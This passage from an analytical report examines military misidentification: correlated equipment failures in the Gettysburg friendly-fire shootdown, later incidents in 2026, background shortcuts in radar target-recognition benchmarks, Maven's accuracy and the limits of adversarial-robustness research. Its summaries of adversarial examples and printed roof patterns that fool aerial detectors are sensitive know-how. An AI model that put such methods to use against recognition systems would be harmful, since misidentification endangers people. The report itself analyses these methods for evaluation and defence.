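If two sources each fail in 1 percent of checks and their failures are independent, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 of the checks, or one in 10,000. If half of each source's failures instead come from something they share, such as a computer program, both fail together in about one check in 200, even though each source's failure rate is still 1 percent. Over a year of continuous operation, the crew would be without both sources for about 44 hours instead of less than one.

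Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. If each source fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of those failures has a common cause, the chance that both fail is about

*β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)².

The table gives results for a *p* of 1 percent. The last column adds a third source that shares the same cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two sources both fail | Three sources all fail |
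|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Adding a third source makes total failure 100 times rarer if the sources are independent, but hardly any rarer if even a tenth of the failures have a common cause. Testers can't tell which row applies by testing each source on its own, because each source fails 1 percent of the time in every row. They have to run the sources together, on the same software and network as in combat, and count how often they fail at the same time.

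There is good evidence that the *Gettysburg*'s faults were connected. Early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the ship work with others, according to Business Insider. The problems affected tracking, identification and weapons coordination. A Navy officer told TWZ that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and needed a software fix across the fleet.

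Eyer went further and wrote that position reports from Link 16, reports of radar emissions and Mode 5 replies repeatedly got stuck in one program, the part of Aegis called Command and Decision. The Navy's later statements about software are consistent with this, but they don't confirm that a single program held up all three.

If Eyer is right, the shared fault may also have disabled the last safeguard. He says the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any missile launch, and the system will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. But a reply stuck in the program could not mark the jet as a friend on the display or block the shot.

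Other problems that night probably had separate causes, since the helicopter landing, the E-2D's radar trouble and the change of watch have no obvious connection to the software. But long hours of fighting can make separate failures more likely to coincide by tiring the crew and straining the equipment.

Shukla names three officers, including the captain, who took part in the decision to fire. If all three were looking at the same faulty picture, they were not independent checks either, and their agreement added little to the evidence that the tracks were missiles.

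### Training or equipment

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training, cohesion and "forceful backup", in which crew members speak up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. This summary mentions no equipment fault. The full report does, but according to AP it largely blamed control-room sailors for being poorly trained and relying too much on technology.

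The Navy has a strong case that inadequate training contributed to the shootdown. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. One strike group official told investigators that the ships never got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. The investigators also concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

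Other crews seem to have coped, which also supports the Navy's case, but only weakly. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the IFF software fault was not confined to the *Gettysburg*, but no other ship is known to have shot down an American fighter. Still, one shootdown among 30 ships would not be surprising if every ship had run the same small risk, and the *Gettysburg*'s equipment may have been worse than most.

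By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, which suggests that it took the equipment faults more seriously than its summary implies. The investigators listed the condition of the ship's IFF and Link 16 position reports among their reasons for faulting the captain, because he could have understood the problems and allowed for them. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the faults meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them.

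Eyer was partly right in predicting that the Navy would blame one captain to avoid awkward questions about its systems. The captain received most of the blame, but Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the strike group. The Navy kept the names and penalties secret. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said only that the measures could range from making someone requalify for a watch to military-justice procedures.

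The charge that the crew relied too much on technology is consistent with the explanation that the equipment was faulty, since relying on equipment is a fault only if the equipment is unreliable. The charge depends on whether the crew could have known that it was. The operators who reset the IFF five times in five hours had clear warning, and they should have told their superiors and the next watch. But according to Eyer, the Navy had delivered the software with significant faults and had not told the ship about them. If so, the crew was in much the same position as the Patriot crews of 2003, and better training would have helped only if it had taught operators to test their displays.

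The most likely explanation is that the faults left the crew without its usual proof that an aircraft was friendly, and that poor reporting and training kept the crew from realising this. Correcting the software should prevent this failure from recurring on any ship that receives the fix, but crews need training to deal with faults that nobody has found yet. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives alongside the repairs, a more balanced response than its public summary suggests.

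### Kuwait and Hormuz in 2026

Two more friendly-fire incidents brought down American fighters during the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Much less is known about them.

On the morning of 2 March, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)).

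Air Data News, citing Air & Space Forces Magazine and The Wall Street Journal, soon reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 was suspected of firing three missiles, one at each jet. Kuwaiti F/A-18s were flying at the time to defend against drones. A video appeared to show an F-15E with both tail fins missing, damage that analysts thought could have come from short-range heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. CENTCOM declined to comment on these reports, so the attribution to a Kuwaiti pilot depends on unnamed officials who described early findings.

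If the reports are right, the three losses were not independent errors, because a pilot who has mistaken one F-15E for an Iranian aircraft is likely to make the same mistake about others nearby. Counting them as three identification failures would then be misleading, as would counting the *Gettysburg*'s two missiles as two failures, since both came from one wrong tactical picture.

On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. Two days later, CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that he ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes this as the first official explanation. Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported the day before the assessment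 that investigators suspected friendly fire (The Jerusalem Post, *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz*).

CENTCOM said that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats against commercial ships and American forces, and that a full investigation was under way. Slayton noted that it was still unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. "Incorrect targeting" could mean that the other crew mistook the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft. It could also mean that the crew fired at a drone and the missile homed in on the F-16 instead, much as Hawley believes a Patriot interceptor did with Nathan White's jet in 2003. In that case, the crew might have identified its target correctly.

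## Target recognition software from benchmark to field

The crew of the *Gettysburg* relied on failing equipment. Automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data, can mislead a crew even when nothing has broken. It learns from example images and may do much worse on images taken from another angle or over different ground. Test scores have often been high despite this weakness because the training and test images came from nearly the same conditions.

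### How the software learns

Most current ATR research uses neural networks, programs that can have millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers give a network images that people have labelled "T-72 tank", "truck" and so on. For each image, the network calculates a score for every class, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the right class's score. After many rounds, the engineers measure accuracy on images they held back from training.

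This procedure doesn't specify which part of the image should decide the answer. If every tank in the training images stands on wet grass and every truck on dry grass, the network can reduce its errors by learning to recognise wet grass. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Held-back images won't expose the shortcut if they show tanks on the same wet grass.

Networks learn from camera and radar images in the same way, but radar images look much less familiar to people. In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an aircraft sends out pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into an image as sharp as a much larger antenna would give. SAR works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulses did not reach. Radar engineers call the speckled ground around it clutter. The bright points change when the vehicle turns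 or the radar views it from a steeper angle, so one tank can produce very different images.

### The MSTAR benchmark

MSTAR has been the main test of SAR recognition for more than 25 years. The US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released this set of images in the late 1990s. It has ten classes of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, a ZIL-131 truck and a D7 bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR in 2025.

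In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. The depression angle is how far below horizontal the radar points. Each vehicle sits in the centre of its image on flat grassland, and most of the public images come from one location. The test images therefore differ from the training images by two degrees of depression angle and very little else. Networks now classify about 99 percent of the test images correctly.

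MSTAR also has harder tests, in which the angle changes more or the vehicles have a different configuration or version. Many algorithms have reached peak performance on those too, according to Liu and colleagues. But the public images limit how hard the tests can be. Nearly all were taken at 15 or 17 degrees, and some classes are missing at the steeper angles. If two versions of a tank stood in similar fields, testing on the second also does little to show whether a network relies on the ground around the vehicle.

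### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Researchers warned in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well on MSTAR by using background clutter that the training and test images shared. Another team later trained a network on clutter alone, and it was right more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts this history and repeats the experiment with a modern network.

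Shaya cut each image to 128 by 128 pixels and blanked out the central 96 by 96, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time. The same type of network scored 99.1 percent on whole images and 98.5 percent on only the central 64 by 64 pixels.

Some of the 73.3 percent may come from shadows. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a shadow is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is tall, so its tip could reach the frame. More importantly, this network was trained on images without the vehicles. Its score shows that the background contains information about the class, but a network trained on whole images might ignore the background and use the vehicle.

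In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much networks trained on whole images rely on each part of the image. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and replaced every combination of these regions with faint noise. They calculated each region's Shapley value, the average amount by which restoring that region raises the score of the correct class. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution. The network that relied on clutter most, at 50 percent, also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, so anyone choosing a network by its MSTAR score would have picked it.

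The same study partly explains how clutter reveals the class. Each class had a typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, which was much the same in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues adjusted the brightness of the ground so that all classes had similar ratios, clutter contributed less, but the larger networks still used its texture. Vegetation height and water content can affect that texture. Nobody outside the original project can fully trace the cause, because the details of the image collection are not public.

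### A larger benchmark with the same shortcut

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles from 15 to 60 degrees. The dataset has about 97,000 distinct images; the published total of 194,324 counts each one twice because it is stored in two coordinate systems. They tested ten networks on the dataset, changing one condition at a time. Guessing at random among the 40 types would score 2.5 percent.

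| What changes between training and test | Best accuracy of the ten networks |
|---|---|
| Nothing (images divided at random) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 43.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Direction the vehicle faces, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 29.0% |

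The networks performed fairly well when the radar signal changed but badly when the viewpoint or place did. Even the 96.4 percent is probably too high. Shaya warns that images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split will put one image from many such pairs in the training set and the other in the test set.

Shaya's experiment with blanked images shows how a change of scene affects the background cue. The networks were trained on sandstone and bare soil, and the new scenes were the city, factory and woodland.

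| What the network received | Accuracy on held-back images from the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes, a network scored eight points higher without the distant background. This is good evidence that networks trained on whole images had been using the background, and that this caused errors in new scenes.

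But removing the background recovered only a small part of the loss, and accuracy still fell from 94.7 to 30.8 percent. One reason may be that the third row still includes background. The typical vehicle fits in a box 45 pixels wide and the visible square was 80 pixels wide, so about two-thirds of the square lay outside the box. The vehicles also look different in the new scenes, where buildings cast shadows over them and echoes from trees overlap them, and a better way of ignoring the ground would not solve that.

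Training only on the vehicle has sometimes helped on MSTAR too. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports significantly better recognition with this method than with training on whole images. Shaya found the method slightly worse in the standard test, where the background is still a reliable clue.

Engineers hoped that foundation models, which train on a very large general collection before adapting to a particular task, would rely less on shortcuts. SARATR-X trained by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. On whole MSTAR images, it and Shaya's ordinary network both scored 99.1 percent. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent, six points higher than the ordinary network. It was therefore better at exploiting the background, and the standard score did not show this. Learning to fill in radar images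 may teach a network a great deal about ground texture, though Shaya did not test that explanation.

When the scene changed, SARATR-X got 16.8 percent right, compared with 22.8 percent for the ordinary network. The two types of network rank in the opposite order in the official results, so neither is clearly better in new scenes. Training on radar images did not solve the problem in either set of results.

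### Missing angles and missing vehicles

A fielded recogniser's set of reference images, like a library of aircraft templates, will lack some vehicles and angles. Shaya measured how missing angles affect accuracy by training networks on images from some depression angles and testing them on others, always with 230 training images per vehicle. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away, and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away.

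Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. A network trained on images taken at 30 degrees correctly classified 71.0 percent of images taken at 45 degrees. When half of its training images were taken at 15 degrees instead, it got 63.9 percent right, because it had fewer images from the useful angle of 30 degrees. This may not hold for an army that has many images at every angle, but few armies have that many images of an enemy's newest vehicles.

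Shaya then tried a library with gaps. Of the 40 vehicles, 30 had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, and the other ten had them only at 15. At 60 degrees, the network recognised the ten 9.0 percent of the time. When no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees, the figure was 22.4 percent. Adding 60-degree images of some vehicles had made the network worse at recognising the others, apparently because it learned to classify any image taken at that angle as one of the 30 vehicles it had been trained on there. About 98 percent of its wrong answers named one of those 30.

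The network's users would have had little warning, since it identified the 30 vehicles correctly 69 percent of the time. In war, the training images are likely to have gaps for enemy vehicles, because an army can photograph its own whenever it likes. A network with such gaps could label an enemy vehicle as friendly or as a civilian truck.

These results cover civilian vehicles and a few kinds of network, and a military programme with secret data may do better. But they show that a score from matched conditions is very weak evidence of accuracy from a new angle.

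### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a similar failure in an experimental target recognition program that had worked well in perfect conditions. Engineers had first given it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*).

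The evidence is one official's remarks, and the published account omits the number of images, the number of classes and how the confidence was measured. Simpson was describing a test, although Air Force Times later wrote that the software had scored 25 percent "in real conditions".

No enemy caused the shift. Simpson blamed the training data, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed at once. The change in angle alone could have caused much of the drop in accuracy. In ATRNet-STAR, the best network trained at 15 degrees got only 21.3 percent right at 60 degrees. The two tests used different targets and probably different numbers of classes, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence.

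Low accuracy would have mattered less if the program had reported low confidence. Suppose a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a missed target. By the expected-harm rule given earlier, firing is justified when the probability that the target is real exceeds 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent.

| True chance that the target is real | Expected loss from firing | Expected loss from holding fire |
|---|---|---|
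| 95% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 6.75 | 0.25 |

If the program reports 95 percent confidence, a crew that believes it will fire, expecting that to do about half as much harm as holding fire. Suppose such reports are right only 25 percent of the time. If a missed target counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrong strike as 9, the expected harm is 0.75 × 9, or 6.75, from firing and 0.25 from holding fire. The crew has followed its rule correctly and chosen the option with 27 times the expected harm. At 25 percent, firing would make sense only if a wrong strike did less than a third of the harm of a missed target.

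This calculation assumes that a quarter of the program's declared missiles were real. Simpson's figure may instead be the share of all images the program classified correctly, in which case the chance could be higher or lower. The 90 percent may also be an average, and the program might have been more reliable when its confidence was highest. Even so, no crew could have used its confidence figures as they stood.

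### Correcting the confidence

Engineers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the network. The simplest common method is temperature scaling. A network with raw scores *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on normally turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number *T*, the temperature:

probability of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / (exp(*z*₁ / *T*) + exp(*z*₂ / *T*) + …)

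A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With two classes and a temperature of 2, for example, a confidence of 90 percent falls to 75 percent, because odds of nine to one become three to one. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits held-back labeled images. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network gives the same answers with different confidence.

Other methods are more flexible. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities, and isotonic regression replaces each confidence level with the share of answers near that level that were correct. All these methods depend on the held-back images resembling those in the field.

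Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), where they found that it corrected most of the overconfidence of the networks of the time on ordinary test images. Two years later, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia and colleagues, tested the method on shifted data, such as blurred or noisy images. A temperature chosen on clean images worked well on other clean images, but the confidence became less reliable as the images got worse. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks held up better, though it also deteriorated. Neither study used military images, and newer methods may do better.

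The scene change in ATRNet-STAR shows how large the correction might have to be. Shaya's network got 96.8 percent right on held-back images from its training scenes, so a temperature chosen on those images would set its average confidence at about 97 percent. For the network to stay calibrated in the new scenes at the same temperature, its average confidence would have to fall to 23 percent. That could happen only if its raw scores were much closer together on unfamiliar images. Shaya calls the network's mistakes confident but reports no confidence scores, so the size of any such change is unknown.

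If a program only has to choose between "missile" and "no missile", raising the temperature can never bring the probability of its preferred answer down to 25 percent, because that probability is always at least 50 percent.

Labelled images from the new conditions are a much better safeguard, and a few are enough to reveal a gross error. If the Air Force program's confidence had been accurate, it should have got about nine out of ten near-vertical images right. At a true accuracy of 25 percent, it would typically get two or three. If the images were independent, a program that was right 90 percent of the time would get three or fewer out of ten only about once in 100,000 tries. Estimating the new accuracy takes more images, because even with 50 the 95 percent margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

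Those ten images may be hard to get. Pedestrians are easier to photograph from every angle than Russian or Chinese missiles, according to the article on Simpson's remarks. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images. But simulated radar images still differ from real ones, so software that does well on them may not do well in the field.

A crew can sometimes recognise the danger without new images, because the sensor's angle is normally known. Shaya suggests comparing that angle with the nearest one in the library for each possible vehicle and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This rule would have flagged the Air Force images, since the program had learned from oblique views and the new sensor pointed almost straight down. It would miss changes that the sensor's settings don't record, such as different ground or fresh paint.

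A crew that knew the true figure was 25 percent would have held its fire and cut its expected loss from 6.75 to 0.25 per target, even though correcting the confidence would not have made the Air Force program any better at finding missiles.

### Maven's accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for a system in military use concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. The figures are for Maven's target recognition software, which finds objects in images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes this software from the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that displays the detections with other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes.

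Bloomberg published figures on Maven's accuracy in 2024. According to Air Force Times's summary of the Pentagon's data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Other summaries differ in the details. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*, says that the task was to identify a tank and that the 30 percent figure applied to snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* says that the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that the software did worse outside deserts because its training data emphasised desert settings. Similarly, a change of scene caused one of the largest drops in performance in ATRNet-STAR.

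The 60 percent most naturally means that Maven recognised 60 of every 100 tanks. If so, it is a detection rate, and the share of Maven's "tank" labels that were right is unknown. At that detection rate, if one object in 100 were a tank, 86 percent of the labels would be right with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, but only 23 percent with a rate of 2 percent.

Reports of Maven's early performance seem to contradict each other, perhaps for this reason. In late 2017, a week into its combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says that more than half of the software's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Software that found 80 of 100 vehicles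 and also flagged 100 rocks and shadows would fit both reports. The reports also concern different places, so the software may simply have done worse in Somalia.

How many tanks analysts and Maven find together depends on how they share the work. If analysts search every image and also use Maven, they miss only the tanks that both miss. Maven misses 40 percent of tanks and analysts miss 16 percent, so if their errors are independent, together they would find about 94 percent. If analysts check only what Maven has flagged, they can find at most 60 percent, and would find about 50 percent if they also reject real tanks at their usual rate. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since snow and camouflage make tanks harder for people to find too. The reports give no figure for analysts in snow, so we don't know how they compare with Maven there.

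Checking only the flagged objects may still be the better choice, because analysts can't look at everything. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images the company collects in a day. If a team had time for only one image in a hundred, it would find fewer than one tank in a hundred without the software, however good its analysts were.

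The software also saves labour later in the process. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This comparison measures the cell's efficiency, not how accurately the software recognised objects. Speed may also weaken the human check. Kraus reports that one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

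The figures from 2024 are probably out of date. Probasco found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed the recognition software getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. The corps tested new versions in exercises every 90 days. This is a practical way to handle distribution shift, as long as someone can tell when the software is wrong. That is easier in an exercise, where the organisers know where the targets are, than in war.

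CSIS wrote in 2026 that the Maven Smart System had by all accounts improved dramatically since those exercises, but gave no recognition rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. According to MeriTalk, the agency has also set formal criteria for evaluating such models and accredited two, one within Maven. No public figure appears to have replaced the 60 percent, although every US combatant command was using Maven by September 2026, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

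Even a new figure might not stay valid for long. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. An update that improves recognition in snow could worsen it in the desert, so testers would need to repeat the desert test as well.

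## Laboratory claims of adversarial robustness

In those tests, accuracy fell when the angle, the ground or the weather changed, even though nobody was trying to fool the software. Machine-learning researchers have also spent more than a decade studying changes that someone chooses because they cause errors. Their experiments are the main evidence for claims that a classifier is "robust" against an enemy, but most measure resistance to one narrow kind of change.

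### Small changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier get it wrong. In the best-known kind, the change is too small for a person to notice. A digital image is a list of numbers, usually three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. If an attacker shifts thousands of them by a few units, each in the direction that favours a wrong class, the effects add up and the classifier may label a tank a truck.

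To measure resistance, researchers set a limit on the change. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "truck" and "frog", the attacker may change each number by up to 8. An image counts as correct only if the network gives the right answer for every change within the limit. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. In symbols, a network *f* passes on an image *x* with the correct label *y* if

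*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every change *δ* that alters no number by more than *ε*.

Testers cannot check every possible change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 17 values, the count of possible altered images has 3,780 digits. Testers instead run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a change that makes the classifier err. The published robust accuracy is the share of images for which the attack finds no such change. A better attack might find one for some of those images, so the published figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

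The limit also excludes most of what an enemy can do. Black-and-white stripes on a truck change many pixel values by far more than 8, so a network could have perfect robust accuracy and still fail to recognise a striped truck.

### Adversarial training and certificates

The most widely used defence is adversarial training. For each batch of images, the training procedure searches for the change within the limit that most increases the network's error, applies it, and then adjusts the network to give the right answer on the altered images. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation, in which engineers look for the network settings *θ* that minimise the average of

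max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of loss(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*).

The search makes training take several times as much computation, and the resulting network is usually less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) is a benchmark of this loss of accuracy. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often an enemy attacks. In an invented example, an ordinary network gets 95 percent of unaltered images right and no attacked ones, while an adversarially trained network gets 90 percent of unaltered images and 70 percent of attacked ones right. The second network is more accurate overall only if the enemy alters more than about 7 percent of the images.

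Adversarial training comes with no proof. A certified defence does, for each image separately. In randomised smoothing, a common method, the network classifies many copies of the image with random noise added, and the class with the most votes wins. If the winner would get a share *p* of the votes and the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, no change smaller than

radius = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. Because engineers estimate *p* from a sample of votes, the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

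If *p* is 99 percent and *σ* is 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the radius is about 1.16. Turning a single black pixel white changes its three color values by 1 each, a change of size 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover even that. Other certificates cover any change inside a patch of limited area, which is closer to a decal on a roof, but they don't cover a change to the whole vehicle.

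A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same within the radius, not that it is right. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes how the Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, exploits this to defeat certified defences. The attack makes changes that are larger than the radius but still look natural, and the defence can then issue a valid certificate for the wrong label.

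### Defences that failed against adapted attacks

Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how a small change to each input value would affect the network's error. A defence can disrupt this calculation without making the network any harder to fool. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on disrupting the gradient in this way.

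The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three forms of gradient obfuscation. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, some add randomness that makes the gradient unreliable, and some run the network so many times in a row that the gradient becomes enormous or vanishes. In each case, standard attacks fail and the defence scores well until someone designs an attack that gets around the obstacle.

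An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, and researchers came to expect anyone proposing a defence to test it against one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that defeated thirteen more published defences, whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adapting an attack cannot be automated.

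Researchers identified five common signs of obfuscated gradients, and many authors began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass the test and still depend on obfuscated gradients.

One likely reason for these failures is that people who invent a defence have little incentive to keep attacking it after their first few attempts fail, while an enemy has a strong incentive to continue.

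Automated testing has still helped. AutoAttack runs four different attacks with no settings to adjust. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's developers applied it to more than 50 published defences, the robust accuracy of most was over ten percentage points lower than claimed. This is compatible with Tramèr's conclusion, because a fixed set of attacks can expose a weak defence but cannot show that a strong-looking one would survive an attack designed for it. In 2025, for example, Kassis and colleagues showed that faulty gradients and lenient testing accounted for much of the apparent robustness of a newer type of defence, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it.

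### Image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, has made results easier to compare. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8, when the best networks classified nearly all unaltered images correctly. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent, partly because some altered images no longer clearly show the original object, even to people. The record has probably risen since 2024.

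These were strong results for a problem on which many earlier defences had failed completely. But a CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, and the score applies to one type of change at one limit. MultiRobustBench tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the networks did worse than random guessing, because an attacker can push a network towards the wrong answer but can't influence a random guess.

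By late 2025, some researchers were measuring probabilistic robustness, which is roughly the chance that a network stays correct when the change within the limit is random. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for it. This measure suits sensor noise or dust, but it overstates robustness against an enemy, because a harmful change may be extremely rare among random ones and still easy for an attack to find. Others have proposed judging defences by how well they adapt to new attacks, which would suit war better as long as the defender notices each new attack and has time to retrain.

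### When the enemy chooses the attack

Many evaluations report an average over several attacks. If a defence is right 95 percent of the time against attack A and 20 percent against attack B, and the testers use A for 90 percent of their trials and B for the rest, the average is 87.5 percent. The same defence would be right only 20 percent of the time against an adversary who always used B.

| Who chooses the attack | Accuracy |
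|---|---|
| Testers, with 90% A and 10% B | 87.5% |
| Testers, with equal shares | 57.5% |
| An enemy who always uses B | 20% |
| An enemy who picks the better attack for each image | 15–20% |

The first two figures differ only because the testers chose different proportions. In the last row, A defeats the defence on 5 percent of images and B on 80 percent, so together they defeat it on 80 to 85 percent, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Robust accuracy uses this last scoring method, which counts an image as a failure if any attack on it succeeds.

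The enemy may find B quickly, because trying each attack once gives a 76 percent chance that B works and A fails. In war, the enemy may not be able to tell whether an attack fooled the software, which would slow the search, but a truck that keeps getting through is a fairly good sign that the attack works.

An average is still the right measure for conditions that nobody chooses, such as the weather. Testers can also leave out an attack that the enemy cannot carry out, such as one that requires access to the images inside another army's computer, but they may misjudge the enemy's abilities.

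### Printed patterns seen from the air

An enemy who can't alter the image has to alter the scene. Researchers have tested this kind of attack by printing patterns that fool a detector in simulation and placing them on or near vehicles.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patterns on the roofs of three cars, on sheets about 1.2 metres long, or on strips on the ground around them. They filmed the cars in a side street from a height of 40 metres in a building, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. In simulation, the patterns reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present by 71 to 88 percent. Outdoors, they reduced it by 25 to 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and the placement.

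The best placement also differed between simulation and the real street. In simulation, strips around the car worked better than a sheet on the roof. On the street, the strips reduced confidence by 57 percent for one car and 25 percent for another, while the roof sheets reduced it by 66 to 80 percent.

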